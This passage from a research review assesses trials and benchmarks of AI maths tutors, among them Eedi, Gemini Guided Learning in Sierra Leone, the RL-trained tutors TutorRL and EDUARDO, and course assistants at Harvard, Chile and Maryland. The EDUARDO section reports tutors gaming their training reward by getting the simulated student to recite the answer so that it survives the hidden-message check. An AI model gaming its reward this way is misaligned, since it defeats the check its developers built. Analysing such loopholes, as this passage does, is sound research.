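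The trial also did not test whether LearnLM's specialised training helped, because it had no comparison group tutored by ordinary Gemini with the same system prompt, notes on misconceptions and supervision. Its results could therefore reflect LearnLM's training, Eedi's question bank, the teachers' work or some combination.

Eedi began a larger trial in the spring of 2026. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, describes four groups, each receiving one kind of help throughout: standard support without a tutor, a human tutor, or one of two kinds of supervised AI tutoring. One AI tutor is given only the current question and mistake, while the other is also given the student's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. The main outcome is an independent standardised maths test, a much stronger measure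 than the next question on the platform. According to Eedi's *Launched*, 1,525 students at ten schools took part. Comparing the two AI groups should show whether information about where a student is in the syllabus improves the teaching. The plan again has a teacher checking every AI message.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google tested the merged model in the Port Loko District of Sierra Leone, at a larger scale and without a tutor reading each message. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) covers 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. Fab AI, which works on educational technology for low-income countries, led the evaluation. Within each school and grade, the researchers chose about half the classes at random to use Guided Learning for eight weeks in late 2025. The rest kept their normal maths lessons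 without Gemini.

Classes with Gemini were to use it in two of their four weekly maths periods, 12 hours in all. The teacher introduced the objectives, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, the class discussed its findings, and the teacher summed up. Google locked the students' accounts to Guided Learning, so nobody could switch to an ordinary chat and ask for solutions. The underlying model was Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro after that.

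Teachers linked the use of Gemini to the national syllabus. They set each lesson's objectives and wrote the opening prompts that students typed in. Their training had shown them how to mention the grade and country so that Gemini's replies would suit the students. They also wrote the beginnings of questions on the board to help students who did not know what to ask. Another organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests. Half the questions covered that term's content, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and work from earlier grades.

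This seems to have kept the chats on the subject. Another Gemini model classified about 97% of messages as belonging to conversations on that term's maths topics. It classified topics but not methods, so a pair could have met a technique their class had not reached without the 97% figure reflecting it. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. In the American programming course, where GPT-4o-mini had no teaching instructions, more than half of its replies were complete solutions. The students, tasks and counting methods differed, but the counting alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Students also adjusted, and conversations aimed at getting a solution fell from 25% of messages in the first week to 6% in the last.

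The classes with Gemini scored 0.258 SD higher on the final test than the comparison classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group past about ten others in a hundred. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion is based on the usual rise in scores in low- and middle-income countries, which is only roughly 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. Scores in the comparison classes barely rose over the term. The SD figure is safer to quote, because most readers will assume that a year of progress means a larger gain.

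The headline also leaves out a second estimate. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students' Mathematics*, by Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar, has two main estimates, which the researchers chose before seeing the final scores and committed to reading together. The headline estimate of 0.258 SD adjusts for students' starting scores. The other compares only final scores between the two sets of classes and includes students who joined during the term. It is 0.216 SD, which is not statistically significant, and is reported in the appendix but not in the main results.

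The adjusted figure is still probably the better estimate. Classes with Gemini started about 0.17 SD behind, and a student who started one SD ahead finished about 0.27 SD ahead, so starting behind should have lowered their final scores by around 0.17 × 0.27 ≈ 0.05 SD. That accounts for the difference between the two estimates. The trial is fairly good evidence that there was a gain, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the gain was.

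Stronger students gained most. Google's estimates give

effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × z

where z is the student's starting maths score in SD. A student one SD above zero on that scale would gain about 0.45 SD, and a student one SD below it about 0.06. The lessons therefore widened the gap between strong and weak students, as Google acknowledges. It suspects that weak reading, poor digital skills and low motivation hold students back. Its own reading test offers no support for the first of these, because students who read English poorly gained about as much as the others.

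The difference between grades was larger still, though the main text does not discuss it. The effect works out at about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but was slightly negative in grade 7, at −0.08 SD. Only 16 grade 7 classes took part, too few to establish that Gemini harmed them, but the trial offers no evidence that it helped them. Both grades had the same feature, teacher training and test, so an average over the two is a poor forecast for any particular class.

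The comparison group also limits what the trial can show about Gemini itself. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so the training doesn't explain the difference in results. But the classes with Gemini also had tablets or computers, work in pairs and a new lesson structure, all of which could have helped. Google describes the intervention as a combination of these things and the teachers' own planning, and makes no claim for the software alone. Separating their effects would require a third group with the same devices and lesson plans but with ordinary Gemini or no chatbot.

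Guided Learning did better in Sierra Leone than GPT Tutor had in Turkey, but the two results are hard to compare. The Turkish trial added GPT Tutor to a few practice sessions at a well-off school, whereas teachers in Sierra Leone built whole lessons around Guided Learning for eight weeks, in a district where students were otherwise making little progress.

Fab AI and Google plan to repeat the trial elsewhere. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* (Fab Inc, 2025) registers a study in grades 8 and 9 in India. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Science* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) registers another in Indian junior schools, the first in this series to test the feature beyond maths. Science will be a harder test of the approach if its questions call for explanations, because a helpful hint can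 then give away much of the answer.

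## Training a model to teach by reinforcement learning

Google's raters judged LearnLM one reply at a time, so its training never measured what a student could do after the conversation. Researchers at ETH Zurich have tried to train tutors on what the student can do afterwards. They set an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, to tutor a second language model that plays the student. They then test the student and use reinforcement learning to shift the tutor towards conversations that ended in better scores. This method needs no pupils or paid raters, and can run thousands of lessons in a few hours of computing. The hard part is designing a test where the tutor can't raise the student's score just by giving away the answer.

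### Testing the student on the same problem

In 2025 Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor called TutorRL from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The simulated student was another small open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers picked 10,000 maths problems that this student solved in 1% to 60% of its attempts, so each problem was difficult but solvable.

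The tutor held eight conversations about each problem. After each one, the student tried the same problem again several times, with the whole conversation still in its input, including everything the tutor had written. Other models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had helped in the way a good teacher would. The conversation's score was

score = s − λ × v

where s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, v is 1 if any judge objected and 0 otherwise, and λ is a penalty that the researchers set. Training then made the replies in higher-scoring conversations more likely.

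Suppose students answer correctly 95% of the time when the tutor states the answer, because they can copy it from the conversation, and 65% of the time when the tutor asks good questions instead. If a correct answer is worth a reward of 1 and there is no penalty for stating the answer, telling averages 0.95 and asking averages 0.65. A penalty of 0.2 reduces the average for telling to 0.75, which is still higher than for asking, while a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 0.45. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the gap between the two success rates, which varies with the problem, the student and the tutor.

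The real results followed this pattern:

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Tutors trained with little or no penalty for giving away solutions often stated them outright or asked only for the last step, such as "2+3=?", even when their prompts told them not to. Raising the penalty did not always help, since the tutor gave away more solutions at 1.0 and 1.25 than at 0.75. Finding a good value therefore takes some trial and error.

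Reinforcement learning did preserve more of the model's maths ability than training by imitation. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same starting model to copy conversations that the judges had approved, its score on a standard test of maths problems fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.8 for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

But TutorRL was often wrong. When Petukhova and colleagues tested it on 1,000 replies to students' solutions, only 39.8% were factually correct, compared with 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own score may be inflated, and it counted misreading the student's work as an error. Even so, withholding the answer is not much use if the tutor misreads the student's work.

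### A new problem, hidden words and two checks

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, published a different training method, EDUARDO, in October 2026. It changes the test so that telling no longer raises the student's score. They used it to train four open models, with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion weights, and kept Llama-3.1-8B as the student.

First, the student faces a new problem that needs the same method, so having copied the answer to the tutored problem doesn't help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of these new problems by changing the numbers or the story, then solved each one from scratch as a check. In one tutored problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m = 7, the answer is 8. In the matching test problem, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14.

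Second, before the student takes the test, the program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's own messages in place.

There is still a way round this. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and then asked the student to repeat it, which put it into the student's notes. Macina and colleagues therefore added two pass-or-fail checks, with a judge model voting three times on each:

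- **Correctness.** The conversation fails if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake standing at the end. It also fails if the tutor gets the student to recite what the tutor has supplied.
- **No handing over of the solution.** The conversation fails if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Phrasing it as a question makes no difference, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor.

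The second check reflects a strict view of teaching. In the factoring example from the start of this report, the teacher wanted the tutor to remind the pupil to look for two numbers with product 6 and sum −5. If the pupil had written only "I'm stuck", that reminder would probably fail the check. EDUARDO's instructions suggest demonstrating the idea on a different example instead, though many teachers would be happy with either approach.

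### Scoring a conversation

The student attempts the new problem 16 times without any lesson, and 16 times after the conversation with only its own notes. If p is the share of correct attempts before and q the share after, the gain is

gain = (q − p) / (1 − p) if q is greater than p

gain = q − p otherwise

Suppose the student gets 4 of 16 right before the lesson and 10 of 16 after it. Then p = 0.25 and q = 0.625, so the gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, or half the possible improvement. Going from 8 right to 12 also gives 0.5. Dividing by the room for improvement lets lessons on easy and hard problems count equally.

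If the student instead drops from 4 right to 2, the gain is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125. If the conversation fails either check, its score is −0.2 regardless of how the student did. A tutor that raised the student from 4 right to 10 by giving away the solution would therefore score lower than one whose student dropped from 4 to 2.

Positive gains also count for less if the tutor writes too much. The budget is 150 tokens, or word pieces, for each reply and 512 for the private working the model writes beforehand. If every reply ran to 300 tokens, a gain of 0.5 would count as 0.25.

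A typical run consisted of 100 rounds of 256 conversations each. It took 10 to 12 hours on eight specialised processors, plus more machines to run the student and the judge. A university can afford this, but a school is unlikely to train a model this way for its own syllabus.

### What happened without the checks

To see what each condition contributed, Macina and colleagues trained the smallest model again, leaving out one condition at a time, and tested each version on 494 new problems.

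| Version of the 4-billion-weight tutor | Student's average gain | Conversations that handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% |

The last figure is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were blank when they reached the student, and a blank message can't reveal anything.

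Without the checks, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, and the student gained just as much. The new problem and the hidden words removed the reward for giving away the solution but did not penalize it. If explaining and asking earn the same score, training does not push a model that starts out explaining everything to change. This was a single training run at one model size, so the exact percentages could easily shift.

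The gain was meant as a proxy for learning, but it was nearly the same whether a tutor taught the student or gave away the answer. It also differed little between other tutors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of conversations and produced a gain of 0.21, while the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave it away in 93% and produced a gain of 0.14. Macina and colleagues themselves call the simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors, and suggest that much of it comes from the student's own attempts during the conversation.

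So the rule that tutors should hold back came from the researchers, who based it on earlier research with people, and not from the simulation. Anyone who had tested the rule on this simulated student would have concluded that handing over solutions does no harm, but the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base did 17% worse on their exam.

The checks also worked less well than one would expect from the rule. Even with all three conditions in place, the small model gave away the solution in nearly a third of conversations. The largest model did so in about 9%, much the same as before training.

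### What the training added and removed

Macina and colleagues then had the 27-billion-weight model take over 100 real tutoring sessions partway through, with another model playing the pupil. They sorted its moves into types, before and after training:

| Tutor's move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asks the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
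| Explains, or works through it with the student | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplies an answer or a step | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praises, checks in or confirms | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one session, a simulated pupil had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic. Katie's went up by 2 each time, and Tom's doubled. The untrained model explained that Katie's was arithmetic because it kept adding 2, and told the pupil to select that answer. The trained model asked what the key difference between the sequences was, and the pupil gave the explanation.

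As expected, the model explains and supplies answers less often, because the checks penalize both. The rise in requests for justification is more interesting because no part of the score directly rewards them. Macina and colleagues' explanation is that only the student's own writing is carried over to the test, so the model scores better when it gets the student to write out some reasoning. That is plausible, but the model's instructions during training also hinted at this approach by stating that students remember best what they "choose, work out, and put into their own words".

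After training, the model no longer stepped back at all to let the student work alone, though doing so is useful. Each training conversation covered a single problem, and the benefit of stepping back usually appears on later problems. Scaffolding is supposed to be temporary, but this tutor had no practice at withdrawing it. It might still question a pupil at every step of a fifth quadratic. Eedi's human supervisors had often cut LearnLM's questioning short for a similar reason. Training over several problems in a row, with a test at the end, might teach the model to step back again, though each lesson would take longer to simulate.

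### Two benchmarks for tutors

The comparisons between EDUARDO and general assistants rest mainly on two sets of tests.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can solve problems, find students' mistakes and write a good next reply. It compares each reply with a human teacher's reply at the same point, using a scoring model trained to prefer guidance over giving away the answer.

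The largest EDUARDO model scored 0.79 on the benchmark's average for diagnosing mistakes and teaching, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80. On one set of chats, the scoring model rated EDUARDO's reply above the human teacher's 89% of the time, and Gemini's reply above the teacher's 75% of the time. But EDUARDO's starting model had already reached 82%, and on a second set of chats, from Eedi, training lowered the figure slightly, from 84% to 82%. Most of the large model's strength on these tests therefore predated its training as a tutor. The smallest model improved far more, from 30% to 78% on the first set.

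A scoring model that always scores guidance above explanation can't identify when a pupil needs an explanation. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, presents a benchmark called TutorMoments that is meant to address this. It uses transcripts of online maths tutoring for American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked the moments when the tutor should have made the work easier to approach (a scaffolding moment) or asked more of the pupil (a rigour moment). The benchmark stops the transcript at such a moment. A language model then takes over as tutor for three messages, with another model playing the pupil. A third model judges whether the tutor did what the moment called for and whether it helped too much.

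These judgements are not clear-cut. When several teachers commented on whether a moment suited scaffolding, they all agreed in 68% of cases. When they commented on whether it suited rigour, they all agreed in 63%. The automatic judge was also much worse at detecting when a tutor had asked more of a pupil than at detecting when the tutor had offered support.

Each model takes the test twice, once with a plain prompt that tells it to use everything it knows about great tutoring, and once with a prompt that states the rubric, including when to support the pupil, when to push and what over-helping means. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, Claude Opus 4.8, a generalist model from Anthropic, handled 21% of rigour moments appropriately with the plain prompt and 83% with the rubric. GPT-5.5's share rose from 5% to 53% with the rubric.

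The human tutors in the transcripts handled only 18% of those moments well. *TutorMoments* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's summary of the work, explains that the annotators had looked for moments when the tutoring could have been better, so the figure doesn't mean that the models are better than teachers. The human tutors were also much more likely than the models to step back and let a pupil work alone.

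### The trained tutor against general assistants

Macina and colleagues reran TutorMoments on 100 moments, with a different simulated pupil and a different judge. Each cell below shows the score for the plain prompt, then the score for the prompt with the rubric, both out of 1.

| Tutor | Supports when support is needed | Pushes when the pupil is ready | Avoids helping too much |
|---|---|---|---|
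| Qwen3.8-27B (EDUARDO's starting model) | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |

EDUARDO was the best of these models at supporting pupils and avoiding over-help with the plain prompt, and was close behind Claude at pushing pupils. That is a good result for a model small enough to run on a single powerful machine. When the prompt stated the rubric, Claude and Gemini did better than EDUARDO at pushing pupils and avoiding over-help.

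Comparing EDUARDO with its own starting model, Qwen, is more informative. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained Qwen scored 0.60 on pushing pupils and 0.81 on avoiding over-help. EDUARDO with the plain prompt scored 0.44 and 0.76. So on two of the three measures, adding the rubric raised scores more than training did. When the prompt already included the rubric, training added only 0.05 to 0.08 on each measure.

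The rubric prompt has an unfair advantage because it gives the model the grading criteria. But a deployer can also write such a prompt, and anyone who can use a strong general-purpose model should probably try that before training a model.

EDUARDO also needs no special instructions, and a school system could run it without sending pupils' messages to an outside company. It wrote less than half as much private reasoning per reply as Claude. Speed matters to a waiting child, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests Claude Opus 4.8 took more than ten seconds per reply with the rubric prompt.

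The same training may make EDUARDO harder to steer. The rubric prompt changed its mix of moves less than it changed any other model's. Deployers who like EDUARDO's style get it reliably, but others may find it hard to get shorter questioning or an early worked example. Google instead trained LearnLM to follow whatever teaching instructions the deployer wrote.

These scores can be compared only within one run. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.21 on rigour moments in the original study and 0.48 in this one, a larger difference than most of those between tutors.

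### Rewarding the qualities of good teaching

EDUARDO rewards a test result and adds two rules. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a judge model, which reads each finished conversation and scores it on eight qualities: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, keeping the load on the student manageable, guiding by questions, getting the student to reflect, adapting to the student and emotional support. An unfinished lesson gets no reward. Before combining the scores, the method compares each one with other conversations' scores for the same quality, because a quality whose scores vary widely would dominate a simple average.

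PEARL's simulated student is also more elaborate. The program lists the pieces of knowledge that a problem requires and tracks which ones the student has mastered as the lesson goes on. It gives each student a profile, including attention and perseverance, so that some students ask for help, hold misconceptions or go off topic.

The training raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100. The biggest rises were in getting students to reflect (37.0 to 82.6) and not giving away the answer (41.1 to 76.5). Two general-purpose models given only a general Socratic instruction still averaged higher, GPT-5.1 with 85.7 and Gemini-3-Flash with 90.4. The final judge was a different model from the one used in training, but it scored the same eight qualities. The rise therefore shows that the tutor acquired the qualities it was trained for, but doesn't show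 how much they help a student.

A smaller study from July 2026 appears to contradict EDUARDO on penalties. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on science questions from Chinese primary-school children, such as why plants need sunlight. A lesson succeeded if a simulated child stated the main idea within four rounds and the tutor never used any of that idea's key terms, such as "photosynthesis".

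With a Socratic prompt alone, the model succeeded on 30% of test questions. Its success rate rose to 50% after imitating example conversations and to 63% after reinforcement learning. When the researchers added a penalty for using the key terms, the success rate fell to 43%, and the model used those terms more often.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged scientific words in general, including those that would have made good hints. Unlike this penalty, which counts words, EDUARDO's check is based on whether the tutor gave away the solution. The drop from 63% to 43% is only six of the 30 test questions, and the researchers put the uncertainty in each figure at about 10 points, so there is too little evidence to conclude that penalties backfire.

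They also report that an untuned model ten times larger used the key terms in 97% of conversations, and take this as proof that size doesn't make a model Socratic. But the small model had a Socratic prompt and the larger one seems not to have had one, so the result is better evidence of default behaviour than of what a large model can do when instructed.

### Specialising in the subject

A model that specialises in a subject rather than in teaching it may also be a worse tutor. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 open models as tutors for middle-school pupils who program a virtual robot by joining blocks. It used 17 scenarios, with mistakes such as forgetting a loop or misusing a sensor. The researchers wanted short, friendly replies that helped the pupil find the fault.

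Qwen3-coder, a model specialised for writing code, scored 52%. Two general-purpose Qwen models scored 78% and 79%, and the better of the two was less than a third the size of Qwen3-coder. Qwen3-coder lost the most on presentation, with 0% for brevity and 18% for formatting, because it wrote long, technical replies suited to a professional programmer. It also scored 44% for hinting without giving the solution, while both general-purpose models scored 69%. The general-purpose models come from later generations of Qwen, so specialisation may not explain the whole gap.

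The revised system prompt, which described the robot in more detail and gave clearer advice on teaching, improved the scores of 10 of the 11 models by 7 to 16 points, while the code model got slightly worse. Even with the revised prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 6% on hinting without giving the solution, which Lane and Kageler attribute to a "helpfulness compulsion" from its original training.

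Nearly all the results in this section depend on AI judges, and their study also shows that such judges can be unreliable. When they tried a small open model as the judge, it gave one tutor's answers 91% to 96%, while a human marker gave the same answers 61%. They then switched to a stronger judge and had a person review its marks.

### Failures that build up over a conversation

CSTutorBench scores single replies, and TutorMoments stops after three, but a homework session can last much longer. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 general-purpose models handled single questions and longer conversations in maths, physics and chemistry. Averaged over all the kinds of harm to learning tracked, failures rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in the longer conversations. Failures in the pedagogical harm category rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. Larger models were not reliably better.

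The researchers wrote the conversations to push the tutor towards failure, so these rates do not apply to ordinary homework. But pupils who want the answer also push for it, and a tutor that passes a one-reply test may give in later in the conversation.

Training on whole conversations, as EDUARDO does, should help with this. But EDUARDO's simulated student is told that it will face a test and should cooperate with the teacher, so the tutor gets little practice with students who ignore its questions or keep typing "just tell me", as the real students in Neagu and colleagues' chat logs often did. PEARL's less attentive students are closer to these real ones.

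### Simulated students and real pupils

Macina and colleagues partly answer the objection that a language model is not a child. Their simulated student makes real mistakes instead of pretending to be confused, the tutor has to find out what is going wrong, and the trained models also did well with other simulated students and other judges. This is reasonable evidence that the tutors haven't just learned the quirks of one student model.

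Good results with a simulated student don't show that a tutor would teach a child anything. The simulated student's weights never change, so its "learning" lasts only as long as the notes stay in its input. It doesn't get bored or embarrassed, and the simulation doesn't cover the following week, when a child might forget the lesson. Science poses a more basic problem, because a model playing an eight-year-old can already explain photosynthesis, while a real eight-year-old may never have heard of it. The tutor only has to get the model to say what it already knows. Zhang and colleagues found that their simulated pupils learned unnaturally well even when they had the real pupil's full transcript to imitate, which is one reason TutorMoments scores only what the tutor does.

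Simulated results can also be misleading. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, LearnLM 2.0 Flash raised the simulated student's success rate by only 4.3 points, against 33.1 for GPT-4o, which gave away far more solutions. But in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils who worked with a closely related LearnLM model under supervision did at least as well on the next topic as those with a human tutor alone. Eedi's prompts and human supervisors helped the model in that study, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a developer who relied on the simulation might have dropped the model before trying it with pupils.

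None of the studies of TutorRL, EDUARDO, PEARL or Wang and colleagues' science tutor reports a trial with pupils. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say their method has not been validated with real students, and urge proper user testing before deployment. One suitable test is the assessment Oreopoulos and colleagues gave middle-school students a week after practice, which covered both practised and unpractised material. Using the same design to compare classes that use EDUARDO with classes that use a well-prompted general-purpose model would show whether the extra training is worthwhile.

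Such a trial would still not test whether the tutor keeps to the syllabus. EDUARDO's score depends on whether the student can solve the next problem, by any method, so a tutor that led a pupil to the quadratic formula a term early could get full marks. PEARL maps which ideas depend on which, but uses the map to simulate the student, not to keep the tutor within what a class has covered.

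## Assistants built for a single course: Harvard, Chile and Maryland

EDUARDO learned one way of teaching and would apply it to any maths problem, whatever the class had covered. A lecturer who wants an assistant for one course can instead give a generalist assistant the course's own notes, problems and solutions. Researchers at three universities did this and ran randomised trials with the assistants. At Harvard, students learned more from the assistant than from a well-taught class. In Chile, emails urging students to use the assistant made no measurable difference to their exam results, but emails on how to study with it did. At the University of Maryland, grades fell in the courses that had the assistant.

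These are not scores for three rival products, because each trial compared something different:

| | Harvard | Chile | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Physics | Econometrics | Many subjects |
| What the researchers assigned at random | Which of two lessons a student took with the tutor | Which students received emails about the assistant | Which instructors added the assistant to their courses |
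| What the comparison group had | A class on the same topic | The same assistant, without the emails | The course without the assistant |
| What they measured | A test straight after the lesson | Midterm and final exams | Final course grades |
| Effect | +0.63 SD | +0.05 SD for "use it", +0.22 SD for "use it this way" | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

### Two physics lessons at Harvard

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran their trial in autumn 2023 with 194 students in Physical Sciences 2, a physics course for life science students, and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. In one week, half the students worked through a lesson on surface tension with an AI tutor at home while the other half learned it in class. The following week they swapped for a lesson on fluid flow, so that an easier topic would not favour either method. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems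 and discuss them instead of mainly listening. It was a strong comparison because the course was already "very, very well taught", according to Miller in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

Kestin built the tutor as a website running on OpenAI's GPT, with a list of activities beside the chat. The team wrote instructions for each lesson and, according to The Hechinger Report, gave the tutor all the correct solutions. KQED reports that Kestin credits the tutor's success to the teaching practices the team built in. He doesn't think the solutions explain it, because other developers had supplied answer keys too. Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* describes two of the teaching practices: students had to attempt the work before the tutor explained it, and the tutor gave help one step at a time.

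Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), citing the 2024 working paper, gives the advantage as 0.63 standard deviations after adjusting for earlier physics results. That would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 past about 24 others. The AI lesson took a median of 49 minutes, compared with 60 in class, according to Liang in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*. Students said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

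Most press coverage instead repeated the claim that students learned twice as much. An independent re-analysis of the public data, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), shows where this comes from. Kestin and colleagues took the median score before any lesson, 2.75, and subtracted it from the median scores afterwards:

AI tutor: 4.5 − 2.75 = 1.75

Class: 3.5 − 2.75 = 0.75

The first gain is 2.3 times the second. If each student's score is compared with that student's own pre-test, the median gains are 1.58 and 1.21, a difference of only 31%. In the re-analysis, the tutor's estimated effect on final scores was a rise of about 19%. This is consistent with "double" because a modest rise in a score can be a large rise in the gain. For example, in the same statistical model, a student who started at 2.75 would gain about 1.5 points with the tutor and 0.85 in class. The 0.63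 SD is the safer figure to quote because the ratio depends so much on the method.

A less obvious weakness is that only 63% of students have results for both lessons. Judging by the counts, 52 students have a result only for the class and 20 only for the tutor. If the less diligent students skipped the lesson they had to do at home, the tutor's average would be too high. Among students with both results, the tutor's advantage drops from 0.69 points to 0.61, so missing students probably explain only a little of the gain.

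The bigger limit is that students took the test immediately after the lesson, and the researchers had written it to cover exactly what the tutor taught. Potkalitsky points to a 2015 review of older computer tutors, which found much smaller effects on standardised tests than on tests close to the tutored material. Two lessons also can't show whether students would keep working with the tutor in week ten. The Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025) reported that follow-up research on how much students retain was still in progress.

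The trial also did not separate the effect of the language model from the effects of the rest of the lesson. Students at home could work at their own pace and make mistakes in private. A web lesson with the same activities and fixed hints would offer the same advantages, but the trial had no group that used one. Kestin and colleagues recommend using the tutor to prepare for class, not to replace class.

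### Two sets of emails in Chile

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested an assistant at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez that let students decide what to ask, unlike the Harvard tutor, which took students through a fixed lesson. The course was third-year econometrics, which applies statistics to economic data. Students must pass it to go on to the master's stage of their degree. About 300 students in seven sections followed a common syllabus.

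Gallegos built the assistant, GPT-UAI, inside ChatGPT, using lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. Every student could open it for free from a link. University rules did not allow Gallegos to withhold it from any student, so the trials varied only what students were told about it.

Before the midterm, a random third of the students received three messages. The first introduced GPT-UAI, the second gave an example of using it to study for the exam, and the third was a reminder with a short video. The share who had used it at least once rose from 51% to 62%, and average use rose from 1.8 times to 3.0. Midterm grades were 0.05 SD higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students who had not received the messages rated the assistant's usefulness at 3.7 out of 10, and the messages did not measurably improve that rating.

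Before the final exam, Gallegos drew lots again and sent three emails to about half the students. The emails recommended using GPT-UAI as a tutor that reasons step by step, supplied prompts for getting practice questions and feedback, and advised students to check its answers. They contained no new course material.

This time grades rose by 0.22 SD, or 3.5 points on an exam where the comparison group averaged 54 out of 100. The pass rate rose from 65% to 77%. The business students gained 5 points on the written part of their exam and almost nothing on the multiple-choice part. That fits advice to practise reasoning through a problem.

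Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The best support for this is that both sets of messages increased use by nearly the same amount, 11 percentage points and 1.2 extra sessions, but only the second set improved scores on an exam. However, the midterm estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to +0.28 SD that includes the effect found at the final. The two effects differ by roughly 0.17 SD, with a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could have produced the difference. The final also mattered more to students, so they may have been more willing to act on advice.

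The evidence on how the conversations changed is even weaker, because GPT-UAI kept no record of individual use. Students instead described their use in a survey stapled to the exam. The share who placed it near the "tutor" end of a scale from 0 to 5 rose from 62% to 73%, though the average did not clearly change. Some students may have based their answers on what they remembered of the emails' recommendations. Since 95% of the comparison group already used other AI tools, students could also have applied the advice in ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini. Gallegos therefore credits the gain to the guidance as a whole, not to a particular change in how students talked to GPT-UAI.

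The result is still useful to a course that already has an assistant, because three emails cost almost nothing to send. The estimate may also understate the advice's effect, because about a third of the comparison group also saw the advice, half of them through classmates. Gallegos estimates a gain of 0.39 SD for students who saw the advice only because of the emails.

### Maryland's assistant and the fall in grades

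The University of Maryland planned to offer its Virtual Study Assistant to all 40,000 of its students. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), its provost, Jennifer King Rice, first asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it. In the autumn of 2025, Liu's team grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and chose 15 of them at random to add the assistant. Their courses, with 2,379 students in all, ranged from English to maths and biology.

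The assistant ran on GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, and used retrieval to answer from readings, slides and lecture transcripts that each instructor had selected. Instructors could choose between two modes. In the default mode it answered directly, and in tutor mode it guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors ended the term in tutor mode, according to Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*

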